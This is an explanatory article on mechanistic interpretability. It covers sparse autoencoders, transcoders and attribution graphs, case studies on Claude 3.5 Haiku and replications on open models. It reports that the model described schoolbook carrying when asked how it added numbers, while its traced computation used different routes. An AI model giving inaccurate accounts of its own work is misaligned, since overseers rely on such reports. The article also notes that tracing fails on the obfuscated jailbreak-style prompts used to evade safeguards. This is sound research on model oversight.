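# What current interpretability tools can and cannot explain in language models

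## How do researchers trace what a language model computes?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain, step by step and in terms people can understand, how a neural network produces its outputs. Much of it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in text and predict what comes next. Developers build a network with billions of numbers, called weights, and a training procedure adjusts them until the predictions are good, so nobody writes the rules the model follows. Anyone who has the weights can recompute every multiplication behind an answer, but listing those billions of multiplications explains very little.

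Researchers therefore look for larger parts, each with a meaning that a person can name, and for the connections between them. A central method is circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, showed how to draw an attribution graph. For one prompt and one output token, this diagram shows which internal parts influenced which others and the output. Reading it takes some knowledge of how the model works.

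### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each token position then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which passes up through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it, first through attention and then through a feed-forward block known as an MLP, for "multi-layer perceptron". If $r_t^{\ell}$ is the stream at position $t$ on entering layer $\ell$, then

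$$x_t^{\ell} = r_t^{\ell} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{\ell,h}(r_1^{\ell},\dots,r_t^{\ell}), \qquad r_t^{\ell+1} = x_t^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_t^{\ell}).$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so at any point the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Circuit tracing depends on separating that sum into its parts.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a set of weights, called its attention pattern, that determine how much information the current position takes from each earlier one. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") computes this pattern, and the OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what information the head copies.

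The MLP works on each position separately and contains thousands of hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function that mostly suppresses negative values, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular text are called its activations.

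### From neurons to features

One natural way to trace what a model computes is to study its neurons, which is easiest when each neuron responds to only one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of an image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the color red or a left-facing curve. Some neurons do behave like this, but many, especially in language models, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of vision-model neurons that fire for both "poetry" and "dice". When such a neuron has a high activation, researchers can't tell from that alone which of the two it is responding to.

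Superposition is the leading hypothesis about why some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A model may need to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, and it could do so by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, because activating one concept slightly activates others with similar directions. But if most concepts are absent from most texts, few of them are active together and the interference rarely does harm. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data do represent features this way. When a network had only two dimensions for five features, it represented more than two of them once the features were rare enough. Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons in large language models, but they still dispute whether superposition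 is the cause.

If it is right, the concepts are still in the activations, spread across many neurons, and a second network might recover them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector $x$, rewrites it as a long list $z$ of feature activations, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

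ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The list is much longer than the input, often 32 times as long or more according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source tracing library. Training minimizes

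$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that adds up the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. The penalty leads the autoencoder to describe each activation with a handful of features from a large dictionary, whereas without it the autoencoder could copy its input in any jumbled form. In practice, many of these features have a recognizable meaning. Researchers find that meaning by running a large body of text through the model and reading the passages on which a feature activates most strongly.

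### Why tracing uses transcoders

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. If one feature comes before an MLP and another comes after it, the first affects the second through thousands of nonlinear neurons, and the effect depends on how all those neurons respond to the particular text.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate the limits of an experiment on one input. The experiment might show that this feature matters for activating a later one, but it would not show whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether the later feature is inactive in some texts where the Polish surname feature is active.

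Their remedy was the transcoder. It has the same form as the SAE, but it has to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, where an SAE reproduces the vector it was given:

$$L_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

Researchers can replace an MLP with a trained transcoder so that they don't have to trace computation through its individual neurons. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later feature at the same token position is then the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation changes with the text, but the dot product is fixed after training, so it also gives researchers information about inputs that nobody has tested.

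Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder features are as interpretable as SAE features. They mixed 50 of each from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and judged each feature without knowing which kind it was. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The sample is too small to show that transcoder features are more interpretable, but it gives no sign that they are less so.

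Ameisen and colleagues went a step further with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Models often carry a piece of information upward by amplifying it again in layer after layer, and a separate transcoder at each layer ends up with a separate feature for each round of amplification. All of these copies would then clutter the graph. A CLT feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

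$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the stream as it reaches the MLP of layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the features that read there, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the CLT's estimate of that MLP's true output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that also zeroes small positive values. The sum runs over all layers up to $\ell$, so features from every one of those layers share the job of reproducing a single MLP, and the training procedure fits them all together. The loss again has two parts:

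$$L = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

The tanh function levels off, so the penalty for a strongly active feature is barely larger than for a moderately active one. The total penalty therefore tracks the number of active features more closely than the sum of their strengths.

### Building an attribution graph

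Training the transcoder takes the most compute, but researchers only do it once per model. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that outside researchers working with open models would need about 210 hours on one H100 (a high-end AI chip) to train a transcoder with two million features for a two-billion-parameter model, and about 3,844 hours to train one with five million features for a nine-billion-parameter model.

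The replacement model uses the CLT in place of all the MLPs. It only roughly matches the original model, because small errors at each layer feed into the next, so to study one prompt, the researchers build a *local* replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the denominators it uses for normalization (a rescaling of the stream before each block), and hold those values fixed. At every layer and position, they also add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate as a constant. This correction becomes an error node in the graph, marking what the CLT leaves unexplained.

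With these corrections, the local replacement model's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but may differ from it elsewhere.

Freezing the attention weights and normalization factors makes the connections between features linear. A head's output at position $t$ is $\sum_s \alpha_{ts} W_{OV} r_s$, where the attention weights $\alpha_{ts}$ depend on the residual stream $r$. Doubling a feature therefore changes both what the head copies and where it copies from, and the two changes multiply. Once the $\alpha_{ts}$ are constants, the head applies a fixed matrix to each position, and doubling its input doubles its output. Normalization also becomes linear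 when it divides a vector by a recorded number instead of the vector's own size. Features and constant errors replace the MLPs, the remaining source of nonlinearity, so every path from one feature to the next consists of additions and multiplications by fixed matrices. However, because the attention weights are frozen, the graph records what information moved between positions but doesn't explain why it moved.

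Each edge then has an exact value. For a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ and a target feature $t$,

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t},$$

where $J_{\ell}$ collects all the frozen routes, through heads and straight up the stream, from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position and layer. Adding up all the edges into a feature gives its pre-activation, the number that goes into JumpReLU. To take invented figures, if one source has activation 3 and weight 0.5 and another has activation 2 and weight −0.25, they contribute 1.5 and −0.5, and the target receives 1. Whether 1 is enough to switch the target on depends on its threshold, and that threshold is the one nonlinearity left.

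*Circuit Tracing* distinguishes four kinds of node: the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each position, the error nodes, and the candidate output tokens. The candidates are the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, with a maximum of ten. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node stops there.

A full graph is unreadable. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The pruning algorithm takes the absolute size of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one, which turns each edge into a share of the target's input. Multiplying the shares along a path, and adding up all the paths, gives a node's total influence on the output. With the shares in a matrix $A$, that is

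$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and edges roughly 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, giving up some completeness to make the graphs small enough for a person to read.

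Hundreds of nodes usually remain in the graph, and researchers do most of the rest of the work by hand. Features in early and late layers tend to be easy to label, because early ones activate on particular words and late ones push the model towards particular output tokens. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and a researcher may need to look at their example texts, the outputs they promote and their neighbours in the graph. Researchers then group features that play the same role on this prompt into supernodes. In a graph for completing the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three features into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no automatic method covered all the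 groupings they needed.

The result is a hypothesis about the original model, and the last step is to test it by intervening on that model. Researchers change a supernode's activation, for instance by multiplying it by −2, and write the altered contribution into the original model's MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. They then run the later layers normally and observe the effect on other features and on the answer.

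In this test, suppressing feature A with attention frozen more or less automatically lowers a feature B that reads directly from it, because the graph and the intervention both depend on the same fixed weights. The test is more informative when it checks whether the effect continues from B to C and to the output, as the graph predicts. Turning a feature off often doesn't change the answer, so researchers push features to negative values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

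### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin" at 98% probability. A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The output alone doesn't show whether the model does the same or memorized a similar sentence in training and jumps straight to the answer.

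In the graph, Lindsey and colleagues found several features that activate on the word "capital", including one that also responds to the equivalent words in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian, and grouped them as "capital". They labelled another group "say a capital" because its features promote the names of capitals in general. A third group, "Texas", contains features that each concern some aspect of Texas other than Dallas or Austin. The labels took some judgement. For example, one feature activates on landmarks in central Texas, but they put it in a group called "say Austin" because it promotes the token "Austin" on this prompt.

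*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces these paths through the simplified graph:

- The "Dallas" features, with some help from features for the word "state", activate "Texas".
- In parallel, "capital" activates "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the probability of "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly by way of "say Austin".
- A direct edge also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin", with no Texas in between.

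So the graph contains both the two-step route and the shortcut, but a direct edge like the shortcut may not reflect a direct step in the original model. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a later LessWrong post, showed in a toy model that a CLT can redescribe a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps.

In the first tests, researchers suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. These results are consistent with two strands that run separately and meet near the end.

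Lindsey and colleagues tested the middle step more stringently by replacing the Texas features with those for other places. They traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and collected the features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they then set the Texas features to −2 times their normal strength and the California features to twice theirs. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability, although the prompt still named Dallas. Swapping in features for Georgia gave "Atlanta" at 78%. Features for the Byzantine Empire, taken from a prompt about Thessaloniki, gave "Constantinople" at 93%, but features for places that are not U.S. states had to be set higher, to about eight times their normal strength.

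Replacing Texas with California gives good evidence that the model represents the state internally and later uses that representation to find the capital. If the answer depended only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have changed it. The swap is weaker evidence of how much each route contributes in an ordinary run, because amplifying the California representation and reversing the Texas one could outweigh a shortcut that normally matters.

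The experiment is now fairly easy to repeat. Neuronpedia, a platform for inspecting model features, reports that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models, including the non-profit EleutherAI. Hanna and colleagues, whose team includes two of the original researchers, ran the Dallas test on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, and also found Texas features in the graph. When they set the Texas features to −4 times their normal activation and the California features to ten times, the top answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%, while "Austin" kept about 9%. The intermediate step is therefore not unique to one Anthropic model, though the swap changed the answer much less cleanly in Gemma.

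## Which behaviours can the tools explain, and how often?

The Dallas prompt is one of about ten case studies in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Four of the others illustrate what the method can explain: how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds a rhyme, adds two numbers, answers one question in three languages, and declines to answer when it doesn't recognise a name.

### Rhyming couplets

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one word at a time could improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose a rhyme first and write the line towards it. The researchers expected it to improvise.

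The graph for "rabbit" showed signs of planning instead. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. These word features seem to be the same ones that activate when the model reads those words. At the end of the line, they fed into features that promote "rabbit" as the output.

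To test this, the researchers changed features on the newline token and had the model write the second line 500 times for each change. Without any change, 22% of the lines ended in "rabbit" and 34% in "habit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features reduced "rabbit" to 2%. When the researchers suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, 73% of the lines ended in "green". In a separate test, adding "green" had an effect only when it was added at the newline token, not at any later token.

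The planned word also influences the words that lead up to it. When the researchers kept "His hunger was" fixed and suppressed "rabbit", the rest of the line changed from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit".

Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. This shows that the model can write towards an injected word, but not that it usually picks one itself. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have had no features for some of the planned words, and the graphs can't show which explanation is right.

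### Adding 36 and 59

To study addition, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. A feature that depends only on the first number produces stripes in one direction, a feature that depends on the sum produces diagonals, and a feature for a particular pair of inputs produces isolated points.

In the graph for 36 + 59, the model works out the answer along two routes at once:

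- A rough route combines "about 36" with "about 60" and arrives at a sum near 92.
- An exact route handles only the last digits. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model's answer is 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the features for pairs of inputs "lookup table" features, because they work like entries in a memorized addition table. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same two routes as before, so the model's description didn't match them.

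The researchers found that the lookup feature was also active in academic citations, and tested it there. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and a model can get that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. After "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", the model gave "995" a probability of 98.6%. When the researchers suppressed the 6-plus-9 feature, the top answer became 1997, at 55%. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the top answer was 1998, at 67%, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

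This is good evidence that one feature has the same function in very different texts. But the graph doesn't show the step before the arithmetic, where the model determines that a citation calls for addition and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues next asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs shared active features for "small", for antonyms and for large size. A separate group of features tracked the prompt's language and selected the matching word for "large".

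If the operation, the word and the language are separate parts, it should be possible to change one without changing the other two. The researchers tested this by swapping each in turn. They took the synonym features and the "hot" features from English prompts and used them in all three languages.

| Features swapped | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "large" | "grand" (big) | Chinese for "big" |
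| Antonym to synonym | "little" | "minuscule" (tiny) | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Small to hot | "cold" | "froid" (cold) | Chinese for "cold" |
| Prompt's language to another | Chinese for "big" | "big" | "grand" |

All nine swaps gave the predicted kind of answer, but the synonym swap needed unnatural strength. The answer changed only when the synonym features reached about four times their normal activation, and the researchers set them to six times.

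The overlap is also less complete than it appears in the simplified diagrams. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained after pruning in all three graphs. English seems to be the default output language, since the shared features for large size often push more strongly towards the English word than towards the others.

To see whether sharing goes beyond a few prompts, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and compared the sets of features that activated on each version. If $F_a$ and $F_b$ are those sets for two languages, the measure is

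$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{|F_a \cup F_b|}.$$

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measured how many features a paragraph and its translation both activated, and compared this with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers and few in the first and last layers, which deal with particular words. They shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially when the languages used different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

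### Known and unknown names

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku begins an apology with 99.7% probability, because it doesn't recognise the name. For Michael Jordan it answers "Basketball". The graphs suggest that declining is the default. Features that mark a conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names add to the effect. When the model recognises a name, "known answer" features suppress both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers.

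Lindsey and colleagues tested this in both directions. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt cut the probability of an apology to 9%, and the model named a sport instead, most often chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt led to words like "Hypothetical". But when they pushed the "unknown name" features to 20 times their normal strength on the Jordan prompt, the model still answered "Basketball" with 99% probability, which they had not predicted. Many of the other tests also needed very strong changes, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

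Even so, the partial mechanism helps to explain a real case of hallucination, in which a language model invents an answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active on this prompt, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. A familiar name seems to have been enough to switch off the default of declining, even though the model couldn't answer correctly.

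### About a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They developed the method and also judged which insights were satisfying. They picked the prompts too, so the figure doesn't apply to a typical sample of what users ask, and a different mix could easily give a very different number.

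The published case studies all come from the successful quarter, and Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, and tried to run those experiments only after settling on a case. This makes it less likely that they chose cases because the tests came out well, but they still chose cases with readable graphs. The studies show that a mechanism operates on particular prompts, but not how common it is. Even on those prompts, Lindsey and colleagues say, the mechanisms they found are a small fraction of what the model computes.

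Some graphs are only partly readable. In one medical prompt, a pregnant patient has high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and the model has to suggest one more symptom to ask about. The graph runs from these symptoms to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions, and then to the model's answer, "visual disturbances". Suppressing the preeclampsia features made the model ask about appetite instead, a question that fits another diagnosis in the graph.

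A second medical graph was much less clear. For a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contained features for two heart conditions, but the listed symptoms barely contributed to the features for one of them, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

Lindsey and colleagues list six situations in which the method fails to give insight:

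- The reasoning runs over several sentences or paragraphs, so it's often unclear which output token to trace.
- The prompt is long. The researchers had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens, which is a short paragraph, and longer prompts can also produce more complicated graphs.
- The model takes many internal steps. Tracing loses some information at each one, and the losses compound.
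- The prompt contains obscure names or deliberately obscured language. The transcoder has probably not learned features for these, so error nodes dominate the graph.
- The question is why the model did *not* do something. By default, the graph doesn't show inactive features or what kept them inactive.
- The answer copies a word from earlier in the prompt. The graph then has an edge straight from that word to the output and explains little else.

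The fifth is a problem for safety research, where people often want to know why a model failed to refuse a harmful request. The study of names partly got around it. The Batkin prompt had already revealed the "can't answer" features, so the researchers could trace back from those features on the Jordan prompt and see what was suppressing them. This only works if someone knows which features should have been active.

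### Replications on open models

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside groups have had to repeat the work on other models. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode Research reviewed these efforts in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, hosted on Neuronpedia. By then, tools existed for small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and Goodfire had used its own version to study how the 2019 model GPT-2 determines which of two numbers is greater.

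According to the review, the replications reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs were generally sensible, though they had missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret. The behaviours in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in many cases there were so many error nodes that researchers could not trace important circuits.

Findings about multi-step reasoning have replicated fairly well. Anthropic released its open-source tools with examples of such reasoning in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, along with examples of representations shared between languages. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes another run of the Dallas test on Neuronpedia's public interface, in which suppressing the "Texas" features changed the answer to "Albany", the capital of New York.

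Planning seems to depend more on model size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoder circuits to study it, and the title gives the main trend. If that trend holds, finding no rhyme plan in a small model doesn't contradict the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A stricter definition of planning than "a feature for the word was active early" also helps. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes two conditions from Hanna and Ameisen's work on rhymes: the model has to predict the word before writing it, and that prediction has to causally affect the word it writes.

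Nobody seems to have published a success rate for any of these open models, or for newer and larger ones. Users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the August 2025 review, but that number measures only the tool's popularity. The informal estimate of a quarter, from a model released in 2024, is therefore still the best available estimate of how often the method works.

### What the explained cases have in common

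Nearly all the prompts that the tools have explained are short. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a paper from April 2026, notes that earlier interpretability work on model failures also relied largely on short prompts or toy settings. Length is only part of the reason the tools fail, because they also fail on short prompts that contain an obscure name or require the model to copy a word.

In the successful cases, a single output token gives the answer: "Austin", "95", "rabbit", or the "I" that begins an apology. The model reaches it in a few steps, which involve concepts people already have words for, like a state, a last digit or a language. The transcoder has features for those concepts, so a researcher can recognise them in the graph.

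It also helps that most of these prompts have a close counterpart, made by replacing Dallas with Oakland, "small" with "hot", or Batkin with Jordan. Researchers can swap in features from the second prompt and predict specifically how the answer should change. This is a much stricter test than suppressing a feature and seeing whether the answer gets worse. It is hard to construct for an essay or a large program, where there is no obvious single part to exchange.

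Each graph covers only one prompt, so Neuronpedia's review compares graphs to "execution traces", which are records of one run of a program. A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. The more general account of addition came from comparing features across thousands of related prompts, which was possible because sums are easy to generate and have known answers.

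## How much do the graphs leave out, and can they be trusted?

An attribution graph can leave out part of what the model computes, or it can show a computation that the model doesn't perform. Missing computation is easier to find because it collects in the error nodes, and researchers can measure how much of an answer depends on them. Nothing in the graph shows which computations are false, so researchers can only find them by intervening on the original model.

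### Scoring a graph

Ameisen and colleagues compute a replacement score and a completeness score from the matrix $B = (I-A)^{-1} - I$, which they also use for pruning. Every path traced back from the output ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error node, and the replacement score is the share of influence that ends at tokens. The completeness score is the average share of each feature's or output's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

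An invented graph with four nodes makes the difference concrete. It has a token T, an error node E, a feature F and an output O. F gets 70% of its input from T and 30% from E. O gets 60% from F, 20% directly from T and 20% directly from E. With a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node, in the order T, E, F, O,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0.7&0.3&0&0\\ 0.2&0.2&0.6&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0.7&0.3&0&0\\ 0.62&0.38&0.6&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

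The bottom row of $B$ gives each node's total influence on the output. T reaches O directly (0.2) and through F (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42), which adds up to 0.62. E accounts for the other 0.38, so the replacement score is 0.62. For the completeness score, F has a share of 0.7 with weight 0.6, and O has a share of 0.8 with weight 1:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7 + 1 \times 0.8}{0.6 + 1} \approx 0.76.$$

The replacement score is lower because losses multiply along a path. If 80% of the input survives at each step, 64% is left after two steps and 33% after five. The completeness score stays at 0.8 however long the path is.

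The scores from 2025 fit this pattern. Ameisen and colleagues report them for an 18-layer research model completing the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". A CLT with 10 million features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features had 0.78 and 0.37. The two kinds lose about the same amount per step, but paths through per-layer transcoders are longer. On another prompt, those paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the CLT. As a rough check, $0.80^{2.3}$ is about 0.60 and $0.78^{3.7}$ is about 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores.

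Pruning removes more of the computation. If pruned nodes count as errors, the completeness score falls as the graph gets small enough to read. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one acronym prompt:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Newer scores are higher. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both models are small, and the scores come from different prompts, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain reflects better transcoders. Reconstruction also seems harder in larger models. The biggest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for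 the 18-layer model, despite having three times as many features.

Both scores also count a feature as explained whether or not anyone understands it, so a graph can have a high completeness score and still mislead its reader. Even for addition, where researchers can check a feature against every possible sum, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some features when they worked only from example texts. They thought one feature was for sums ending in 5, when it was for adding a 6 to a 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for something like refusal, which may have dozens of closely related features.

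### Running the model on features alone

A more demanding test leaves out the error corrections and runs the whole replacement model on its features. In this test, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the test fairly hard by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still cites this figure.

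Agreement can be much higher on narrower material. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time on prompts designed for that study. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap between 50% and 98.7%, so neither number means much without a description of the test.

Despite its name, the replacement score doesn't measure how well the replacement model works as a whole. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) groups it with measures of local reconstruction, and judges replacement by the full replacement model's output. The score can get worse even as that output gets closer to the original model's. Researchers in Neuronpedia's 2025 review trained GPT-2 transcoders further to make the two outputs match. The KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions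 are, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, going from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried to train for the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

### Where the error collects

Tracing can fail completely on a prompt without the average score showing it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malicious software that was disguised with erratic capitals and jumbled letters. The graph contained features related to refusal near the end of the prompt, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. They think the CLT did badly because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts. If so, the tool is least informative on the unusual inputs that people use to get around a model's safeguards.

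One remedy would be a larger dictionary, with features for rarer kinds of text. Whether that would be enough depends on what the error consists of. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this question in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They call the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter", and they split it in two:

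$$x - \text{SAE}(x) = b^{*}x + \text{nonlinear error}.$$

Here $x$ is the original activation and $b^{*}$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from $x$. If the SAE's only problem is a missing feature, the missing contribution lies along some direction in $x$, so a linear prediction should recover a good part of it. The nonlinear error is the part of the error that no linear prediction from $x$ recovers.

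Much of the error was predictable. Across the SAEs, the best linear prediction explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, and usually 70% to 95% of the variance in its size. Larger SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

The nonlinear part of the error is more worrying for tracing. In middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew by orders of magnitude with the number of active features fixed, while the linear part shrank. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better procedure for choosing active features reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

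This suggests that a bigger dictionary of the same kind would still leave some error. The evidence is indirect because it comes from SAEs, not transcoders, and the differences between the two new SAEs are small. In other layers, the nonlinear error did fall somewhat. Nobody knows exactly what the nonlinear error contains, but it may include curved representations, which don't break down into separate directions. Both parts of the error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

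### Features that other features switch off

Error nodes at least appear in the graph. A suppressed feature does not, even if its absence decides the answer.

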